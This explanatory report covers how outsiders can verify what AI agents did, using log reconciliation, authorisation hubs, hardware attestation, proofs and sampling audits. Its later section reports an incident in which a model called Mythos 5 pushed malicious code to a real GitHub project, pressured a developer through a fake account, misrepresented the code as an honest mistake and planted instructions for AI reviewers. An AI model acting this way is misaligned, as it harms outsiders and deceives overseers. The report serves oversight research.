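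The checking software can fail as well. Oswal and Cadeddu disclose that one of their own verifiers showed a ready status for fifty days while verifying nothing. A customer can guard against this by changing one entry in a copy of the package and checking that the program rejects the altered copy. The system is running only in a few private pilots, and Oswal and Cadeddu claim no measured results from them.

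Old export packages are also worth keeping, because a customer can detect a rewritten ledger only by comparing it with an earlier export. A customer who exports once a month may still have to trust the vendor for several weeks of records at a time.

### Requests and their effects

An honest recorder outside the operator's control may still record only what the agent asked for. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes an agent that makes an approved change to a database. The call succeeds, but the change also triggers a database rule that adds a notification nobody approved. A receipt containing only the request and the word "success" would omit the notification.

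An agent may send a payment request and lose the connection before the answer arrives. Its log then shows a request but no result, so a reader can't tell from the log whether the money moved. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that crashes and timeouts often leave only partial evidence. It also describes an agent that makes two bookings for a trip with a €1,500 budget. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. Each service could issue an accurate receipt, and a verifier would notice the problem only by adding the two amounts.

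Dai and colleagues tested what happens when false information enters before the recorder sees it. They altered a harness to change the output of a failing software test to a pass, and to send this false result to both the model and the log. The outside record of model traffic then contained the same false result. But the researchers had also recorded each program's exit code, the number it returns on finishing, which shows whether it failed. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change, and raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

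The best record of an agent's action is the one made as close as possible to the action's effect. For a payment, that would be the bank's statement, and for a database change, the state of the data afterwards. For an email, the mail gateway's delivery record is better than the agent's tool call, though it does not show that anybody read the message.

### Comparing two records in both directions

An auditor can compare a second record with the agent log, which is called reconciliation. In the table below, both logs list the emails with attachments that the agent's account sent on one day. The short codes stand for the attachments' hashes.

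| Time | Agent log | Gateway log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Outside counsel, 7c1 | Outside counsel, 7c1 | Match |
| 09:45 | Client, 2e8 | Client, 2e8 | Match |
| 10:20 | Client, 5d0 | No entry | Only in agent log |
| 11:05 | Outside counsel, 9a4 | Outside counsel, 9a4 | Match |
| 11:30 | No entry | Reporter, 3b7 | Only in gateway log |
| 14:15 | Outside counsel, 6f2 | Outside counsel, 8c9 | Attachments differ |

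Each log has five entries, so an auditor who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong. Yet only three entries match.

The auditor first looks for each gateway log delivery in the agent log, to test whether the agent log is complete. The 11:30 email to the reporter and the 14:15 email with attachment 8c9 are missing. The auditor then looks for each agent log entry in the gateway log, to test whether the logged emails went out. The 10:20 email to the client and the 14:15 email with attachment 6f2 have no matching delivery.

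Unmatched entries need explaining, but the explanation may be innocent. The gateway may have rejected the 10:20 email, or the harness may have logged it without sending it. At 14:15 the harness may have recorded the wrong file, or a mail filter may have altered the attachment on its way out. The 11:30 email is the most worrying, but a person using the agent's account could have sent it.

Better records would settle some of these questions. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each message, so that an auditor can tell the agent from a person using the same account. Zhao also wants every email to have an identifier that appears in both the agent log and the gateway log. Matching emails by timestamp is a poor substitute, because even in Zhao's example of a clean match the two logs are a second apart.

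The auditor should also match each delivery in the gateway log to no more than one email in the agent log. Suppose the agent log lists the 09:10 email twice, although the gateway delivered it once. If the auditor checks only whether each logged email appears somewhere in the gateway log, both entries pass.

Dai and colleagues found this weakness in their own comparison when they gave a model their rules and asked it to add false entries that the check would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, because the check tested only whether the outside log contained that sentence. The researchers then changed one line so that each outside entry could support only one entry in the agent's record. They told the model about the change, and it failed in all 50 new attempts. However, the stricter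 rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original rule had flagged none.

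## Checking authorisation before an action runs

Comparing two logs can show the firm that its agent emailed a reporter, but by then the reporter has the document. To stop the email, the firm needs a check that runs before the gateway sends it and blocks anything unauthorised. Outsiders can take part by vouching for the facts the authorisation depends on.

### Evidence from outside institutions

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) borrows the idea from how societies regulate doctors and finance officers. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration. In Salfeld-Nebgen's model, an agent can likewise plan freely but cannot carry out certain high-risk actions on its own. A separate program, the hub, controls those actions and permits each one only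 if the required evidence is complete and valid.

Suppose a clinical agent concludes that a patient needs a controlled painkiller. It first declares to the hub that it intends to prescribe. The hub sends back a random identifier for the request, such as int-9d2e, and a list of the evidence it requires. In this case, the agent needs statements from the patient's electronic health record, a drug-interaction service, and a service that checks registrations with the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

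The agent then contacts each source, which checks a single condition and returns an attestation signed with its own private key. The signature covers the source's name, the identifier, an expiry time and the facts, so the agent cannot change any of them. Salfeld-Nebgen calls the agent a courier because it carries evidence that it cannot forge.

When the agent submits the attestations, the hub checks the signatures against public keys it already holds. It confirms that no attestation is missing or expired and that each has the right identifier. Then it copies the signed facts into a fixed policy. The policy is ordinary code, so the same facts always produce the same answer. The hub refuses by default. For this prescription, the policy requires a clear interaction check, a valid DEA registration that covers this class of drug, and a patient aged 18 or over.

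| What happens | Why the hub refuses |
|---|---|
| The agent writes its own interaction clearance | The signature does not match the service's public key |
| The agent reuses a clearance from another prescription | The clearance has a different identifier |
| The agent submits at 12:06 a clearance that expired at 12:05 | The evidence is out of date |
| The health record service does not reply | A required attestation is missing |
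| The health record gives the patient's age as 16 | The policy requires an adult |

If everything passes, the hub either issues the prescription itself or gives the agent a signed token that permits only this action. The hub records the decision and the original attestations in a tamper-evident log, so a third party can later recheck the signatures and rerun the policy.

Once the action is complete, the hub signs a receipt, which can count as evidence for a later action. For example, if a patient has transferred from elsewhere, the policy also requires a receipt showing that an earlier action released the patient's medical records. This receipt is signed by the hub that authorised the action, not by the service that received it. It is more convincing if the hub also carried out the action, because a hub that only hands over a token needs another source to confirm whether the agent used it.

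The published example does not show whether a clearance is tied to a specific prescription. The sample attestation from the drug-interaction service records only that the check found no problem and that the drug is a controlled substance. It does not include the patient, drug or dose, and the policy does not mention the drug or dose either. The link therefore depends on what the hub and the service attach to int-9d2e. If both record a dose of 5 milligrams and the hub enforces it, the agent cannot get clearance for 5 and prescribe 50. Otherwise, a wrong prescription could go through with every signature valid.

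The model also depends on reliable sources. A valid signature shows that the attestation of the registration was signed with the DEA service's key, but the service could be wrong, or someone could have stolen the key. The sources may also not be independent of the operator. In Salfeld-Nebgen's other example, an agent that releases software needs attestations from a testing system, a code review system and a security scanner. A software company often runs all three itself, so they are independent of the agent but not of the company, like the firm's mail gateway. An operator that runs the hub could add its own source to the list of public keys.

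### A click in the chat window and a grant

Many policies also require a person's approval. The easiest way to get it is for the agent to ask in its own chat window whether it should send the summary to outside counsel, and wait for a click. But the agent's software controls both the question and the record of the answer, so a hijacked agent could display outside counsel's address while sending the summary to a reporter, or log a click that nobody made.

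AIMS, an IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues that has no legal force, describes an agent identity management system. Under the draft, confirmations in the agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", so the agent has to obtain a grant from the authorisation server before it acts. The server can, for example, send a notification to the person's phone, where the person approves or refuses the request in a separate app. The agent never handles the person's password, and the draft also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's own credentials.

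A grant that lets the agent send email in general is still too broad, because a hijacked agent can use it for any recipient. Zhao's invented policy therefore requires a grant that names the recipient and includes the attachment's hash. One email in Zhao's case meets this requirement. The authorisation server logs a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent sends the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivers a file with the approved hash to the approved address at 10:02:15.

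Two days later, the agent emails an attachment to a press address after a click in its chat window. The agent log contains the click, under an employee's account. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant for the email, so Zhao concludes that the email broke the policy.

The gateway delivered the email anyway, because it only recorded deliveries. Zhao recommends that, before delivering an email, the gateway check for the same grant that an auditor would look for afterwards. It would then stop unauthorised emails.

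AIMS does not require a grant to list the recipient and attachment, though Zhao suggests a future version could. AIMS does describe a similar protection for requests between a service's internal programs. Suppose a payment service receives an agent's access token, which is valid for many payments. The service can exchange it for a short-lived transaction token that includes the amount of the current payment. A thief who finds the transaction token in a log file cannot use it for a larger payment.

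Even a precise grant does not show what the person understood when they approved it. Otsuka and colleagues argue that people approving actions through a separate channel, such as a phone, cannot keep up with autonomous agents. Zhao would let a person approve a batch, such as several named documents for one recipient, partly because people who have to approve every action may stop reading the requests. *Mandato* includes plans to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request.

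### Trusted execution environments

Sometimes the evidence has to be about a computation. Before permitting a prescription, for example, a hospital may want to know that the agent calculated the dose with the approved program. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub would accept either a hardware-based or a mathematical proof of this.

The hardware version uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine. As Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the chip encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the machine's operator does not have, and it detects tampering. It also measures the software it loads at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier can compare this measurement with that of the program an auditor approved.

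The signed measurement proves that a genuine chip loaded this software. This can help in checking an agent, because the measurement would change if an operator replaced the agent's harness with a version that omits log entries, as Dai and colleagues did in their experiment.

But the measurement does not show that the software is free of bugs or that the documents the agent reads are genuine. An approved harness running an approved model can still read a malicious document and follow the instructions in it. Otsuka and colleagues similarly argue that credentials proving what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

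Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a TEE moves the verifier's trust to the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

The effect on speed depends heavily on the chip and the software. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that a TEE reduced the throughput of Nvidia's H100 chip by 4 to 8 per cent, and by less with larger batches. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger effect on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The start of a reply took 22 per cent longer to arrive with a small model and 28 per cent longer with a larger one. Throughput fell by about 15 and 17 per cent. (The paper gives these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides them by the lower speed.)

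On Nvidia's newer B200 chip, Asad and Grunseid reduced the performance loss to between 1 and 3 per cent with careful configuration, but unmodified software lost 30 to 40 per cent. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting communication with and between the chips, while the computation itself ran at almost full speed.

These studies measured only performance. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, assumed the hardware was secure. Wang and colleagues switched off Secure Boot, a standard start-up protection, for their tests.

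### Zero-knowledge proofs

The mathematical version does not require trust in a chip manufacturer. Whoever runs a computation also produces a proof, a file that a checking program accepts only if the stated output follows from the stated inputs, apart from a negligible chance of error. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond that fact, so an AI company could prove which model it ran without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

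In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) writes the claim for a language model as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, W the weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the company did not choose. The company publishes a fingerprint of W in advance. If the proof is valid, the company did not substitute a cheaper model, cut the reply short or tamper with the random choice of words.

For an agent, x includes everything the model has read. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in one of the client's documents to email the folder to a reporter. The instruction becomes part of x, the model writes the tool call, and the proof is valid because the model produced that output from that prompt. The proof does not show whether anyone at the firm wanted the email sent, or whether the gateway sent it. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that information from outside tools is true.

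Proofs are better suited to showing which model is running. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), this use received considerable attention at the workshop because it would let an auditor tell whether a company is running the model that outsiders evaluated or a modified version.

The technology has improved quickly but still uses a lot of computing power. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the model, and 94 times under the heaviest load.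 Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than most real conversations contain, and does not allow random sampling. Solberg adds that, by default, a proof covers only the first token after the context. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also works in batches of 24 requests, so at its reported speed a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

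Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents, and checking the proof took 19 seconds. If an agent had to wait for a proof of that size to be generated and checked before each of 20 tool calls, its task would take about 37 minutes longer. Sable is not zero-knowledge either. Solberg estimates that it would leak a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and intends it for models whose weights are already public.

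Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Solberg found that Sable's version chose the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions, so a company would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers. Song avoids this by checking random samples of the model's ordinary computation, which gives a weaker guarantee. With the default settings, a company could skip almost half the work on every reply and still pass the check.

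At these speeds, proofs of a language model's output are more practical for an audit than for a check that an agent has to wait for. A dosage formula is a tiny computation by comparison, so proving it should take much less computing power, although Salfeld-Nebgen gives no measurements. TEEs are easier to use before an action because the chip measures the software once, at launch. Under AIMS, a system that issues credentials to agents can request evidence from a TEE before issuing them.

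### When to check first

Checking a signature or a policy is much faster than proving what a model computed. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, report that their early prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a fuller check on changes to computer infrastructure took 58.3 milliseconds on average over 10,000 attempts, with one attempt in a hundred taking longer than 171.3 milliseconds. *Faramesh* (2026) finds that the delay depends on the size of the action and the policy, so it need not grow with the model. Collecting statements from several outside institutions is likely to take longer, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the overhead may be out of proportion for routine actions.

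A check also needs a rule for cases where it cannot reach an answer. If the drug-interaction service is down, Salfeld-Nebgen's hub refuses the prescription. Engineers call this failing closed, and it could leave a patient in pain until the service comes back. If the hub let the prescription through, an attacker could bypass the check by taking the service offline. An audit after the event avoids this dilemma because missing evidence may delay its conclusion but does not delay treatment.

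A prior check, like a gateway's log, misses any action that takes another route, as the tests in *Faramesh* confirm. The organisation also has to decide in advance which actions need checking, and may overlook one that turns out to be dangerous. Facts can also change between the check and the action. If the DEA revokes a registration at 12:03, an attestation that expires at 12:05 still passes at 12:04. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk, but the agent then has to collect evidence more often.

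The most serious limit is that someone has to write the rule as code. A policy can compare a patient's age with 18, but it cannot determine why the agent is requesting the drug. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this problem to a doctor who follows every procedure while prescribing for an illegitimate purpose, and concedes that an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the policy. Someone who reviews the whole sequence and its results afterwards has a better chance of noticing the harmful plan.

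Checking authorisation before an action runs can make that review easier. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, auditors reconstructed the full authorisation history for 9,991 of the 10,000 attempts without matching logs by hand, compared with 2,300 using standard audit logs.

It therefore makes sense to reserve outside evidence for actions that are dangerous and hard to undo, as Salfeld-Nebgen recommends, and to use simpler automatic limits for the rest. Even this limited use is demanding for the outside parties, because a service that vouches for prescriptions has to answer whenever an agent is about to prescribe, whereas an auditor can examine three months of emails in one visit.

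## How an outside verifier reaches a verdict

The conclusion an auditor can reach after reviewing a month of an agent's emails depends on what the firm claimed. In Zhao's teaching case, the firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as worded, because it does not specify which emails count, which period it covers or whether a click in the agent's chat window is an approval.

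### Auditable claims

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when whoever makes the claim has settled four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies no policy to compare the agent's actions with.

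The firm's rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of a policy called P-7. That version requires a person to have approved a grant for the recipient and attachment before the email was sent. The auditor will check the claim against the agent log, the grant log and the gateway log.

The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original sentence. It excludes emails without attachments and all of April, and it lets one approval cover a batch of documents. A client who saw "supported" next to the original sentence would think the verdict applied to the broader claim, so the firm should publish the rewritten claim with the verdict.

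The decision rule has to be set before the records are examined, because once the firm knows that an email went to a press address after only a click, it has a strong incentive to argue that clicks count.

Other common claims need other records. To check that the deployed agent is the one the firm documented, an auditor needs run records that identify the model, the tool definitions and controls such as approval steps. To check that a log is "complete and tamper-proof", the auditor needs a checkpoint held by another party and a second record that the agent does not write. Even then, Zhao says an auditor cannot confirm "tamper-proof", because the tests can show that the log matches the checkpoint but not that nobody could ever have tampered with it.

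### The email case

Zhao allows three verdicts. A claim is supported when the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action met the policy. It is contradicted when the records establish that at least one genuine action in scope broke the policy. In every other case it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

Zhao takes the March claim through five states of the evidence.

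| Evidence | Finding | Effect on the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's configuration only | The agent may email any domain, and has an approval step | Undecidable |
| Three logs agree on an email to outside counsel | This email met the policy | The auditor still has to match every other email |
| A click in the chat window, a delivery to a press address, and no grant in a complete grant log | This email broke the policy | Contradicted |
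| An email with no grant named in the agent log, and a missing hour in the grant log | Undecidable for this email | No support |
| A valid signed log of three emails, and four in the gateway log | Undecidable for the fourth email | No support |

The configuration shows that the agent could email anyone, although its job involved only one outside lawyer, and the firm might want to fix that. But the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent in March.

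The firm lost an hour of the grant log when it moved its storage, and no surviving record shows a grant for the email. Zhao considers it a mistake to report a violation, as a hurried auditor might, because the grant may have been in the lost part. The auditor should report the gap as a record-keeping failure and leave undecided whether the email was authorised.

The fourth email also lacks a grant, but a person may have sent it from the agent's account, and P-7 covers only emails the agent sent.

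### Why one exception is enough

The press email is enough to contradict the claim about the whole month, even if the auditor has no other records from March. Zhao's proof uses the gateway's delivery record and the agent's own log to establish that the agent sent the email. The authorisation server logged every grant, and the agent's team cannot alter that log. It contains no grant covering the email, so the claim is false in every history of March that fits these records.

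The proof requires a complete grant log. If the missing hour had come shortly before the press email, a person might have approved the email during that hour, and the auditor could not have called the email a violation.

Supporting the claim takes far more. The auditor must match every delivery in March to a grant and show that no email left by another route. Zhao's proof about omitted emails shows that the agent log alone is not enough, and a similar proof applies to approvals. If the independent records show that a person approved the recipient but not which attachment they approved, the person could have approved a different document, so the auditor cannot support a claim that people approved what the agent sent.

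These results show the minimum evidence an auditor needs, but that minimum may not be enough. Zhao has not tested the method on real auditors. To do so, a researcher would plant known violations in a set of records, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

The rule also awkwardly gives "undecidable" to a firm that loses its grant log but "contradicted" to one that keeps a complete log containing one mistake. Zhao asks whether a missing record should ever count as a violation but does not answer. Treating it as one would punish honest accidents, and reporting it separately works only if clients take notice. A client's contract could require the firm to keep certain records and make losing them a breach in itself.

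### What comes from professional assurance

Accountants have long checked claims in roughly this way. In an assurance engagement, a professional examines somebody's statement against set criteria and gives an opinion on it. ISAE 3000, the international standard for engagements other than financial audits, requires practitioners to ask before accepting the work whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the necessary evidence. Zhao's policy corresponds to the criteria, the actions and period to the subject matter, and the records to the evidence.

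Zhao takes the distinction between occurrence and completeness from ISA 315, a standard for financial audits. To test completeness, a financial auditor starts from an outside source, such as a customer's confirmation of a sale, and looks for that sale in the books. Zhao's auditor similarly starts from the gateway's log.

Zhao leaves out three parts of professional practice and says the verdicts are not assurance opinions. One omitted part is materiality, which is how large an error must be to matter to the people relying on the statement. A financial auditor can approve accounts that contain small mistakes, but under Zhao's rule, an unapproved email contradicts the claim whether it has a lunch menu or a client's contract attached.

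The definition of an auditable claim does not require the auditor to be independent, so the team that runs the agent could fill in the worksheet and announce the result itself. Even if the records were excellent and the verdict correct, a client would have to take the team's word for it. Professional audits have rules about who may do the checking, and third-party verification of agents would need them too.

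Zhao also leaves out sampling, which can reduce the work a great deal but changes what the auditor can conclude.

### What a sample can show

A program can compare recipients and hashes for a million emails, so an auditor can check every one against P-7 instead of taking a sample. Other policies require somebody to read the content. If the firm forbids summaries that reveal more than the recipient needs to know, the auditor will probably read a few thousand and draw a conclusion about the rest.

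Suppose the agent took a million actions, and the auditor draws 3,000 at random and finds no violations. If a share p of all the actions broke the policy, the chance that one random draw is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all 3,000 are clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The auditor then looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

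The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.1 per cent of the actions broke the policy. In a million actions, that still allows about 1,000 violations. The next table shows how easily a clean sample can miss them.

| Violations among a million actions | Chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% |

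There may be no violations at all, since 1,000 is an upper limit. But a clean sample can't show that every action followed the policy, so the firm would have to make a weaker claim, such as that fewer than one action in 500 broke it. Tightening the limit quickly adds work, because an auditor has to read about 30,000 actions to rule out a rate above one violation in 10,000.

Whether 1,000 possible violations are acceptable depends on what the actions are. They might not matter much for calendar entries, but they would be alarming for prescriptions. A sensible auditor would check all of the most dangerous actions and sample the others, with a separate limit on possible violations for each group.

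The calculation also holds only if the auditor samples from a complete list of the agent's actions. If the agent took 5,000 forbidden actions that were missing from the log, no sample from the log could include them. The 0.1 per cent limit would apply only to the logged actions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar problem. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the full records of the model's runs, and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. But the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, which no one could have found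 by reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully.

### The AI Security Institute's investigation

Records can show that an agent broke a rule without showing why. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced this problem after a separate incident in July 2026.

UK AISI was testing how well models could attack a simulated computer network, and had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI then found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

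In the worst run, Mythos 5 could not solve the task by permitted means, so it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It used a fake account to press the developer to approve the code. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious code back. The project never accepted the code, and AISI found no real harm.

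AISI had the transcripts, and the submission and comments were on GitHub's systems, so there was little doubt about what Mythos 5 had done. In Zhao's terms, the submission alone contradicts any claim that the model stayed within its task. Its motive was much less clear. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

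In AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident by replaying it. When a task becomes too long for a model to handle at once, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 resumed its task from the edited summary, while a simulator without internet access answered its tool calls. In separate runs, the researchers interrupted the model to ask whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

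After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack, including in all 25 runs with 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in all but 3 of 25 runs.

An ordinary audit could not have produced this evidence, because a log records only what happened. A replay lets an investigator change what the agent knew and see whether it acts differently. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook a real person for a simulated one, correcting the mistake should have made attacks less common. The corrections changed its answers but barely changed its behaviour, so the mistake is a poor explanation for the attacks.

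The model's arguments were also one-sided. When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was simulated, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training had favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

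The replays don't clearly establish what Mythos 5 intended. Much of the evidence about its reasons is its own written reasoning and answers, which the researchers had no clear way to verify. Its answers also changed during the task, and it became more likely to describe the developer as simulated as it got further in. With some other models, the gap between words and actions nearly disappeared when the researchers asked whether the developer was real instead of whether an attack would cause harm. In a broader test with 100 invented scenarios, models often described an internet service as real in one part of a transcript and simulated in another, so an investigator could quote either passage as the model's belief.

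Another difficulty was that the replays were simulations, and a model that suspected this might have behaved differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. In the broader test, it wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with less than 10 per cent for Mythos 5.

In a separate study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

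Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer models do better. In AISI's broader test, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised a test and behaved accordingly. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 per cent of the broader test's runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The low attack rate is consistent with both explanations.

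Neither organisation was strictly a third party, because AISI ran the agent and Anthropic supplied the model. AISI is therefore sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR may also be able to investigate matters that AISI could not. Järviniemi and colleagues lacked information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so they have only indirect evidence that the training was to blame.

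In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. This access does not cover details of the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company can require limited redactions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The same article reports that Anthropic expects an outside evaluator to have expertise, financial and operational independence, freedom to publish, and enough access to see how the company trained its models.

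### AI models as verifiers

Investigations like these involve more text than people can read. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed these, which would have taken one person about 85 working years at a minute each.

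Having a model read everything avoids sampling uncertainty, but the model may miss incidents. Claude found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four is a small number. Even if the four were typical, a reviewer that notices only about half of such incidents would have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four.

A reader's mistakes affect a sample in the same way. The best model in Dai and colleagues' experiments flagged 49 per cent of altered records and 5 per cent of clean ones. An auditor who used a reader with those error rates to look for policy violations in 3,000 actions would have about 150 false alarms to sort through. If none of the flags were genuine, the upper limit on the violation rate would be about 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, or about 2,000 violations per million actions.

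Published accuracy figures also need careful reading. Zhao reran a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations, in which automatic checkers look for agents that have more permissions than their jobs require. A set of five fixed rules scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the six data sources, and on two of them the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. For three of the sources, an AI model had supplied the answers the benchmark treats as correct, so a high score there would partly measure agreement with that model.

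An agent may also try to influence the model that checks it. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight more of Mythos 5's runs from the AISI test, and that in five of them the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. Someone who uses a model to audit an agent's log should expect similar attempts, since the agent wrote much of the log.

An agent's ordinary reasoning can mislead the reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic concluded one of its AI monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. For the AISI incident, The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic believes its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. To avoid being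 misled, the reviewer could judge the tool calls and their effects before it sees the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation altogether would go too far, because Järviniemi and colleagues found the written reasoning essential for understanding the incident.

A model may also go easy on its own work. Elena Kvochko, the chief executive of Trustguard AI, recommends having one AI system check another, and told Oreskovic (2026), in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, "You don't want AI to grade its own work." Kvochko was giving an opinion, but AISI's investigation shows how the problem can arise in practice. Järviniemi and colleagues used Anthropic's Opus 5 to classify every model's output, including its own. By that classification, Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent of runs in the broader test.

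If Opus 5 was lenient with itself, the true figure is higher. It clearly wasn't lenient with every Anthropic model, since it gave Mythos 5 the worst result of all, but it could still be biased towards its own output. People or another company's model could check for this bias by classifying some of the same transcripts. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a statistical framework from 2025 for assessing how reliable AI graders are.

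For now, AI models are much better suited to finding exceptions than to ruling them out. If a model flags the press email, an auditor can check that the email was delivered and that no grant covered it, so the finding no longer depends on the model. When the model flags nothing, the auditor has no such record to check and has to rely on an estimate of how often the model misses exceptions.

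## How many organisations use third-party verification

In June 2026, 14 per cent of respondents to a small US survey said they used external audits or third-party assessments to test their AI systems. This is probably the most useful estimate of how many companies let outsiders check their AI at all. Fewer companies are likely to have had an outsider check what an agent did, but this figure doesn't show how many.

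### A survey of 101 US companies

The figure comes from *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE* by HFS Research, a market research firm. HFS worked with QualiZeal, which sells software testing services, and surveyed 101 quality and technology leaders at US enterprises. Respondents could choose several testing methods from a list.

| Method in use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
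| Developers or testers review a sample by hand | 73% |
| Existing automated tests, adapted for AI | 61% |
| Infrastructure monitoring | 59% |
| Performance metrics tracked by the data science team | 53% |
| User feedback and incident reports | 49% |
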